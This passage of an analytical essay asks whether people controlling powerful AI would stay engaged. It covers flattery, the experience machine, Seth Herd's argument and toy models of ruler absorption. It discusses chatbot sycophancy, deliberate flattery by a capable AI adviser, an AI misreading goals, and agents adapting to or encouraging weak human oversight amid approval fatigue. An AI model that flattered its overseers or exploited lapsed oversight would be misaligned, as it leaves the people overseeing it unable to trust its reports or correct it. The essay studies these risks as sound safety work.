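Even then, the player may not feel that he has enough influence. Lammers and colleagues found that gaining influence didn't reduce people's wish for more power. If real influence doesn't satisfy that wish, an imitation probably won't either. It would have to attract people by being more fun than running something real, perhaps because they wouldn't have to deal with resignations or regulators.

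Someone who stays in office for fear of prison wants to be safe, and the only artificial version of safety is a mistaken belief that there is no danger. An adviser might persuade them of this, but events could prove it wrong at any time.

### Travis Kalanick's physics

Travis Kalanick, who co-founded the ride-hailing company Uber and no longer works there, has described getting a sense of discovery from chatbots. According to Gizmodo's *Billionaires Convince Themselves AI Chatbots Are Close to Making New Scientific Discoveries*, he said on the podcast *All-In* on 11 July 2025 that he followed lines of thought with ChatGPT or Grok to the edge of what was known in quantum physics, and then looked for breakthroughs. He called this "vibe physics" and said he had got "pretty damn close to some interesting breakthroughs".

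Kalanick also called himself an amateur and said one had to "double and triple check" any apparent discovery. He didn't think the chatbots of the time could come up with new ideas. Gizmodo argued that such systems couldn't make scientific discoveries at all, which is no longer true. The article reports no specific result that a physicist could assess, so it doesn't show how close he came to a discovery.

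Kalanick complained that the chatbots stuck to conventional wisdom, and compared getting one to accept a new idea to pulling a donkey. He said it would eventually agree that he had something. Agreement won this way may be more rewarding than instant agreement. In a 1965 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Darwyn Linder, people liked someone who came round to a good opinion of them more than someone who had praised them from the start.

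However, when a chatbot changes its answer, that may be a poor sign that the user is right, because persistence is sometimes enough to change it. Naveed and Fain asked their four chatbots factual questions, then had a simulated user repeatedly argue for a wrong answer. By the end, the ordinary version gave the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the version told to put accuracy first and 9% for the heavily flattering version.

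*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a related problem in a task where people tried to guess a hidden rule about numbers. Ordinary chatbots behaved just like chatbots told to give examples that fitted the user's current guess. Each new example seemed to confirm the guess, so the exchange felt productive even if the guess was wrong. When people instead saw random examples that fitted the true rule, some contradicted their expectations and made them reconsider.

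These experiments show that a chatbot can give someone the experience of solving a hard problem, including resistance and a final concession, even if they haven't solved it. The experiments can't show whether Kalanick's ideas were good, and he evidently knew he needed to check them.

His physics hobby doesn't seem to have replaced his work. In *Travis is Back*, published in July 2026, Horowitz and Danco announced an investment in his robotics company, Atoms, and wrote that he had been building it for eight years. As investors, they have a reason to praise his dedication, but he was clearly still running a company a year after the podcast. One man's hobby is weak evidence, though it is consistent with such experiences competing mostly with leisure rather than with work.

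### Whether people want the real thing

Many people would say that they don't want an imitation at all. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the classic version of this argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. A person floating in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain would feel and believe that they were writing a great novel or making a friend.

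Nozick thought we would refuse to plug into an experience machine for life, because we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. He also thought we want to be a certain kind of person, and that someone floating in a tank isn't any kind of person. If he was right, a founder who wants to build a great company would not be satisfied by merely experiencing building one.

Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which would bring about any change in the world that a person could have made. He thought this wouldn't satisfy us either, because we want to make a difference ourselves. That seems right for founders who want to be the ones who succeed, but Clara, the biologist who mainly wanted a disease cured, should be happy with it.

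Philosophers have since put such choices to ordinary people. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Dan Weijers (2014) gave students a version close to the original, and 84% refused to plug in. *Nozick's experience machine*, by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), reports that 71% refused the machine but only 47% refused a pill with similar effects. The tank and electrodes seem to put people off as much as the loss of reality does.

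Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the question in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* He asked students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave. One version of the scenario gave no details of their real life. In others, they were really in a maximum-security prison or were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

| Experiment | Choice | Share who chose the artificial life |
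|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter the machine | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter the machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill with similar effects | 53% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, real life unknown | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, real life in Monaco | 50% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, real life in prison | 87% |

Far more people were willing to stay in the machine than to enter it. Half would have given up a life of wealth in Monaco to keep the life they knew. If people cared only about reality, it shouldn't matter whether they were already in the machine. The difference suggests that people who refuse to enter are partly just attached to their present lives.

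Weijers tried to remove this attachment by asking what would be best for a stranger who had already spent about half of his life in a machine. Respondents then split 55% to 45%. Many people therefore seem to care about reality for its own sake, but many others don't, or don't care enough for it to decide their answer.

The answers are hypothetical and come from fairly small groups. Someone who says he would stay in the machine might panic on learning that his children weren't real. But the attachment De Brigard found could matter for ordinary products such as chatbots and games, because people can take them up gradually. A person can start with ten minutes, and by the time the product takes up most of the evening, it is part of the life they don't want to leave.

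Hindriks and Douven also offered people a pill that would help them function better in the real world, and nearly nine in ten were willing to take it. People don't seem to mind artificial help as long as it keeps them in touch with reality. A founder who would never live in a fantasy may gladly use an assistant that makes her more effective, and that assistant may also flatter her.

### Signals that people don't reject

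People can refuse a false signal only if they know it is false. Nozick's subjects know what the machine is when they choose, but few people choose to be flattered. Park and colleagues cite research showing that people readily spot flattery aimed at others but are less suspicious of flattery aimed at themselves.

Knowing a signal's source doesn't always weaken its effect. Cheng and colleagues gave 801 people the same replies about a conflict, telling some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Flattering replies shifted people's judgments about as much in either case. But the participants didn't know that the replies were flattery, so the study doesn't quite test whether people accept praise they know to be false. The players in the guessing game knew they were being flattered and were still pleased.

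Other research more strongly suggests that people want the real thing. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, found that messages from an AI made people feel more heard than messages from other people did, but that the effect weakened when people knew the source. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some ChatGPT users who noticed its sycophancy objected to it, while others welcomed the support. Knowing that a response is artificial or flattering therefore helps some people resist it, but not reliably.

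Some signals are accurate. Someone who wins a game of online chess really has beaten another person, and a player who climbs from 50,000th to 500th in the world has improved. Nozick's objection doesn't apply because the player isn't being deceived, but the achievement has almost no consequences outside the game.

Golf already works this way for some chief executives. Lowering a handicap takes skill and practice, and other club members recognize the achievement, so the player can take satisfaction in it without being deceived. The companies of the chief executives who golfed most did worse, which is some evidence that a real but trivial achievement can compete with an important one.

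A founder whose rivals are all building rockets won't impress them with a chess rating. But groups can change what they admire, and the rating would start to count if the rivals took up chess too. A product that drew in a whole circle of friends might therefore satisfy the wish for rank better than one that flattered each of them separately.

Any good puzzle will do for someone who enjoys solving problems, so that drive is the easiest to satisfy artificially. Purpose is the hardest because it depends on real outcomes.

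| Drive | Signal it responds to | Evidence for a substitute | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Respect from people whose opinion matters | Flattered chief executives were more overconfident, and most people chose a flattering chatbot over neutral and challenging ones | People didn't seek less human company after three weeks of flattery, and no study tested whether they worked less |
| Power | Other people doing what one wants | Online games let players direct real people in trivial matters | Nobody has shown that this reduces the wish for power elsewhere |
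| Fear of losing a position | Assurance that no one can take it away | Flattered chief executives kept failing strategies despite bad news | The danger remains, and events can expose it |
| Competence and enjoyment | Progress on a difficult problem | Games can make players feel capable, and better computer leisure cut young men's hours by an estimated 2.2% | The estimate borrows its last step from research on pay, and few of the men ran anything |
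| Purpose | Evidence that the goal has come closer | People can believe false reports of success | It works only until they find out |

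## Whether the controllers of powerful AI would stay engaged

Chatbots and games don't seem to have drawn many driven people away from their work. But someone in sole control of a superintelligent AI would have far better substitutes for work, and perhaps no rivals left to work against. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, the AI alignment researcher Seth Herd puts the chance of a good outcome under one such ruler, if secure, at 90% to 99%, though he would prefer a slowdown or pause in AI development.

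Herd's forecast is mainly about how the ruler would treat everyone else. But it depends on the ruler staying engaged, because Herd expects the ruler to become wiser by thinking, listening to critics and changing his mind, which a ruler absorbed in comfort would not do.

### A secure ruler with an honest adviser

Herd points out that no ruler in history has been safe. Most monarchs and their families risked a painful death if the monarch lost power. He thinks fear and competition made many monarchs worse people, and that a ruler whose AI could stop any rebellion would gradually become a better one. If he is right, history is a poor guide to how such a ruler would behave, because all past rulers had to worry about losing power.

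Rulers have also lacked honest advice. In 1959, the party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production. To reach the target, farms slaughtered dairy cows and breeding stock, which crippled later production. The party chief killed himself in 1960. An AI has no career to protect, so Herd expects it to give a ruler the bad news that officials would hide.

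A ruler could still order the AI to flatter him, but he would remember giving the order, whereas ordinary self-deception works because people don't notice they are doing it. Herd considers such deliberate self-blinding an act of weakness, and so unlikely in someone who would seize control. Herd also expects the ruler to have decades or centuries to reconsider, during which critics will call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and he will probably ask the AI whether they have a point.

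This argument is stronger against the risk of the AI deceiving the ruler than against the risk of him becoming absorbed in other pursuits. Herd expects the ruler to be happy, because he only has to ask the AI how to become happy and fulfilled. An honest AI might tell him, correctly, that he would be happier if he stopped reading reports about flood defences and spent his days composing music with friends. He could take that advice without believing anything false, and then nobody would be supervising the AI.

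A brief period of engagement might be enough. A ruler who cared only slightly about other people could tell the AI to make their lives better and then spend the next century composing music. His absence would hardly matter if the AI understood the request and carried it out reliably. But if it took "better" to mean "calmer" and began sedating people, the only person with the power to correct it would not be paying attention.

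### Comfort, distraction and approval

Herd developed his argument in a debate with a writer who posts as cousin_it. One reader who joined in argued that comfort makes people complacent, because they usually make moral and intellectual progress when necessity or an unpleasant experience forces them to. The reader imagined a three-year-old to whom an AI gives whatever he asks for, and who faces difficulty only if he requests it. He probably wouldn't grow into the best version of himself. The comparison is unfair because an adult ruler would start with decades of habits and setbacks behind him, but those habits might fade if nothing required them.

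The same reader expected distractions to improve along with everything else. Discontented people often try entertainment and shopping first, and examine their lives only when these stop working. Sergey Brin's return to Google fits this fairly well, since he might have stayed away if something had kept him happily occupied. Herd's ruler has centuries to become bored with his pleasures, but an AI might prevent that by supplying new ones.

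Another reader doubted that safety would make a ruler feel secure. Many people who live in comfort and good health still worry about what others think of them, and a dictator might keep trying to control people's opinions of him. Herd agreed that this wish would persist, but thought it far milder than the fear of being overthrown and tortured. He thought it might even help, since the easiest way to be admired is to do things that people like. He also accepted that the AI could make everyone admire the ruler, but thought that forced admiration would lose much of its appeal.

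Wanting real approval could protect a ruler from absorption, because he would have to keep paying attention to people. But he might not be able to tell real approval from an imitation. If he learns about public opinion only through his AI, he has no rivals whose behaviour he can check its reports against, and invented praise may please him as much as made-up ratings pleased the students in the status experiment.

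A third critic called Herd's optimism "wishful thinking" that excuses the cruelty of past rulers by blaming their circumstances. Herd replied that most powerful people still have more empathy than sadism, and that he had never called the arrangement safe. Neither can point to anyone who held absolute and permanent power, so both rely on evidence from people in very different situations.

### Whether the adviser would stay honest

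Herd concedes that today's AI models are highly sycophantic and that their successors will be too, because of how developers train them to be useful. He expects the problem to shrink before AI becomes able to take over the world. He argues that a system that can out-plan and out-invent every human must be good at telling truth from imagination, so one that unknowingly flattered people would be "a weak sort of ASI".

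An adviser can know the truth and not tell it, as when a courtier who sees that the war is lost assures the king that it is going well. Greater intelligence in an AI would cure sycophancy that comes from confusion, but it could make deliberate flattery more skilful.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that user ratings can reward flattery. The researchers looked for conversations with the AI model Claude that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Among conversations that users had given feedback on, those with a moderate or severe risk of this got a higher than usual share of approving ratings. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. Its developers had built it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes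 gave the riskier answer a higher score.

In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand risked severely distorting the user's beliefs. Developers also train models on more than people's short-term reactions. So the ratings show an incentive to flatter, but not how strongly it will affect future systems.

Herd makes his most important concession in the last footnote of his essay. He writes that leaders tend to acquire sycophants and that an objective AI would only partly make up for them. He also expects leaders to tell their AI explicitly to be sycophantic, because people avoid those who raise painful questions. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that a ruler is unlikely to blind himself on purpose.

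A ruler could cut himself off from the truth gradually. He might ask the AI for shorter reports in his first year and a kinder tone in his second, then in his third ask it to leave out anything that could wait. Each request would seem sensible, especially to a busy man, and he might never realize that he had chosen to be deceived.

### Which request comes first

One reader's objection to Herd can be explored with a small calculation. Suppose that each day the ruler has a small chance, ε, of asking the AI to help him reflect honestly on what he is doing and taking the answer seriously. He also has a small daily chance, δ, of making an irreversible request that absorbs him for good, such as a change to his own mind. Assume that he never makes both requests on the same day and that both chances stay constant.

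The ruler asks for reflection first if he does so today, or if he makes neither request today and reflection comes first from tomorrow on. Write P for the probability that reflection comes first. Then:

P = ε + (1 − ε − δ)P

Solving for P gives:

P = ε / (ε + δ)

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.004, this is 0.001/0.005, or 20%. On average he makes one of the two requests after 200 days, with an 84% chance of making one within the first year. The figures are invented, but they show which quantities matter.

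| Daily chance of reflection | Daily chance of absorption | Reflection comes first | Average wait for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 20% | 200 days |
| 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 20% | 2,000 days |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 50% | 500 days |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 67% | 667 days |

The result depends only on the ratio of the two chances. If the ruler were ten times slower to do either, the odds would still be 20%, so having centuries to reflect doesn't help if he has just as long to make the other request.

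Herd could reasonably reply that the chances wouldn't stay fixed. An honest AI might warn the ruler before he did anything irreversible, and if that cut δ from 0.004 to 0.0005, reflection would come first two times in three. The formula is also too optimistic about the ruler, because it assumes that reflecting once protects him permanently. If even a small daily chance of absorption remained after reflection, he would almost certainly become absorbed eventually.

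Absorption may not be permanent, however. Suppose an absorbed ruler has a daily chance ρ of coming back to his duties. Over a long period, the share of time he spends engaged is:

ρ / (ρ + δ)

If δ is 0.004 and ρ is 0.01, the ruler is engaged 71% of the time and away for about 100 days at a stretch. These absences might be tolerable if nothing urgent happened during them. Being able to interrupt a ruler therefore matters at least as much as his being hard to tempt.

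### What success has tested

People who keep working despite unlimited comfort have resisted a real temptation, but this predicts how the controllers of powerful AI would respond to a new one only if people who resist the first also tend to resist the second.

Suppose resistance to ordinary luxury and resistance to the new temptation each follow a bell curve, with a correlation of r between them. If the controllers are two standard deviations above average at resisting ordinary luxury, which puts them ahead of 98% of people, their expected resistance to the new temptation is 2r standard deviations above average.

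| Correlation between old and new resistance | Share of people with less resistance to the new temptation |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 73% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.3 | 27% |

Nobody has measured this correlation. It would be positive if successful people have unusual self-control in general. It could be negative if they turned down comfort because they badly wanted to win, and the new experience felt like winning. Wei Dai has warned that human values may fail outside the conditions that formed them, which is a reason not to assume the correlation is high.

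Founders also had competitors when they chose work over comfort. A founder who spent two years on a yacht could have lost her market to someone who kept working, so she may have stayed at her desk because of the competition rather than because yachts didn't appeal to her. Her record is therefore evidence of how she behaves when she has competitors.

### After the rivals have gone

A complete victory would remove some of the reasons for working. Suppose a controller gets 3 units of benefit from status, 2 from power, 2 from enjoyment and 5 from avoiding the dangers of leaving, while the leisure he gives up is worth 9. The benefits of working total 12, so he works. If he then defeats every rival, the danger disappears and the status he gets from staying ahead might fall to 1. The total is now 5, so he stops. Hobbes's kings similarly turned to ease and flattery once their thrones were secure.

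The wish to achieve something particular, such as ending a disease, is more likely to last after a controller has defeated his rivals. But once a superintelligent AI is doing the research, his own ideas may add almost nothing. He can still contribute oversight, though he will put time into it only if he believes it makes a difference.

That belief may not last if the AI keeps getting things right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people supervise AI agents, participants saw less value in checking after repeated success. Checking less is sensible for small tasks an agent has done correctly a hundred times, but it is riskier for a ruler, because a single serious failure might end his control. A long run of successes is also weak evidence of how the system would behave in a situation it hasn't met.

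Still, victory may be a long way off or never come. Controllers with rivals would probably stay at work while they made many of the most important decisions, which counts in favour of Herd's view. A ruler who did win completely would also have no deadline, so he could check the AI's plans as slowly as he liked, though he might not bother.

### Successors

Even if the first controllers are unusually driven, their successors may not be. Heirs who run family firms, for example, work shorter hours than hired executives.

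The Tianqi Emperor of China, who inherited the throne in 1620 at the age of 14, is an extreme case. He loved carpentry and was apparently good at it. According to the traditional account, the court eunuch Wei Zhongxian deliberately brought him state papers when he was busy with his tools, and the emperor would tell Wei to deal with them. Wei used this authority to purge his opponents. The emperor was working hard at a difficult craft, but someone else was governing.

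The risk also builds up over a series of rulers. If each has a 10% chance of becoming permanently absorbed, the chance that five in a row all stay engaged is:

0.9⁵ = 0.59

So there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five rulers gives up control in practice. An AI might extend the first ruler's life and make succession unnecessary, but then the same person would be tempted for centuries to give up control.

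A board or an electorate could choose successors instead of leaving control to heirs, and could look for people who take oversight seriously. But a candidate for an established position doesn't face the same hardships as the person who created it, and voters may prefer a charming candidate to a diligent one.

### What a group adds

Sharing control among several people gives some protection. Herd thinks a small, cooperative group would be safer than one person, mainly because an exceptionally cruel member would be less likely to get full control. A group also has other members who can carry on if one loses interest.

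Suppose five people share control, any three can act, and each has a 10% chance of becoming absorbed. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least three stay engaged is the sum of the chances that none, one or two are absorbed:

0.9⁵ + 5(0.1)(0.9⁴) + 10(0.1²)(0.9³) = 0.590 + 0.328 + 0.073 = 0.991

If five members of a ruling group each have an independent 90% chance of staying engaged, the chance that at least three do is 99%. But the five might all use the same product, which captures either everyone or no one. The chance would then be only 90%, the same as for a single ruler.

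Reality would probably be somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared product captures all five people, and each person also faces enough individual risk to bring their total chance of being captured to 10%. The chance that at least three stay engaged is then about 95%. Adding more people can't raise it above 95%, because there is still a 5% chance that the product captures everyone.

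A group of rulers is more likely to stay engaged than a single ruler only if each member is more likely than not to do so. If each person had a 40% chance of staying engaged, the chance that a majority of five would do so is only 32%.

The members of such a group would probably depend on the same AI, move in the same circles and care about one another's opinions, so a game or simulated world that one of them enjoyed could become the thing they all competed at. But a colleague can notice that someone has stopped coming to meetings and fetch him. That works only if the colleague sees the absence as a problem and the rules let the remaining members act without him.

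### Being busy is not the same as overseeing

A controller could also work long hours and still oversee very little. In a comment on an earlier discussion, Herd called hereditary monarchs perhaps the closest historical comparison. He thought many had ruled well, and that bad rule often came when the people around a monarch drew him into their own status games. Such a king might spend long days deciding who could sit in his presence and learn nothing about the harvest.

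People who use AI agents can fall into a milder version of this. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* described writing prompts, approving actions and repeatedly asking the AI to fix problems while thinking only about whether the final result worked. One asked an agent to write software, checked a few functions and carried on without reading the rest. Some noticed only later that they had stopped paying attention. Participants often checked more carefully when they thought the stakes were high. A ruler might do the same if he could tell which decisions mattered.

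Approving everything also becomes a habit. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, new users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more freedom. Some of that trust may be justified, since the product has improved. But people who see confirmation requests all day start to accept them without looking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit it by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

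The scale of the work would make this much worse for someone in charge of a very powerful system. Suppose an AI makes a million decisions a day that deserve a look, and a conscientious ruler spends ten hours a day reading about them, at five minutes each. He gets through 120, or about one in 8,300. Even five such rulers could cover only about one in 1,700, so they would depend on the AI, or another AI, to choose and summarise the cases.

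*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act faster than people can review. Reviewers begin to trust the output too much, and repeated requests tire them until they approve automatically. Eventually they may lose the knowledge needed to spot a mistake. This can happen long before anything visibly goes wrong, so a good record doesn't prove that people are still checking.

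A ruler may also hand over the judgments that only he can make. Some of the Claude users studied by Sharma and colleagues addressed the AI as "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Others sent personal messages that the AI had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These cases were rare, and most involved parts of life, such as relationships, where people are often vulnerable. A controller can defer to good advice and still oversee the AI. But if he asks it what he ought to want and then approves whatever it proposes, he is no longer directing or checking it, however many hours he works.

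### Delegating in order to win

The controllers of powerful AI could lose control even if comfort never tempts them to stop working. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that competition will push people to hand decisions to AI even if they would rather not, because those who refuse will be replaced by those who delegate. A company that insists on close human oversight will be slower than one that lets AI choose its investments and suppliers, and may go out of business.

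Suppose two companies use equally good AI, but one waits a day for a person to approve each important decision and the other acts within an hour. If the AI is usually right, the second company will win customers from the first. The first company's board may then replace its chief executive because of the delays, even if she works harder than her rival. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* described the same pressure on a smaller scale: "if we do not use AI tools, we will be behind".

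Governments face this pressure too. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who formally make decisions but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law says. Officials could still review the AI's work, but they might need more AI to understand it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly predicts that a commander who keeps slower human operators may look irresponsible if the enemy has replaced its own with AI.

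A strong drive does not ensure that controllers will keep checking the AI's work, and it may make them less likely to. Someone who badly wants to beat a rival has more reason to remove anything that slows them down, including their own review. Sergey Brin, for example, is hardly absorbed in pleasure, and he has pressed Google to move faster. Competition keeps controllers working but also gives them a reason to stop checking. Once they have won, they have more time to check but less reason to keep working.

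Oversight may be less of a disadvantage than the argument implies. Checking can also prevent expensive mistakes, so a slower company could end up better off than a rival whose AI lost a billion dollars overnight. Rivals could also agree on common limits, though each would worry that the others were cheating. Delegation doesn't always mean losing control, either. People routinely delegate while keeping the power to change the goals and take the authority back, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. It defines disempowerment as permanent only when there is no longer a realistic way to restore human influence. The danger is that many reasonable decisions to delegate together weaken the institutions people would use to restore it.

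To keep overseers alert, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, splitting long tasks into shifts, and having people regularly do the work without AI so that they keep their skills. It also proposes tracking whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its user gets tired, which might mean that the agent is adapting to weak oversight or encouraging it.

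An employer can require all this of its staff, but a ruler with absolute power would have to impose it on himself. He might, for instance, order the AI to suspend his entertainments every hundredth day and show him the worst things that had happened since the last time. Herd thinks people who already hold secure power are unlikely to commit themselves to a fixed path, because that would mean giving up freedom. If so, controllers would need to accept such rules before their power was secure, while colleagues, voters or rivals could still insist on them.
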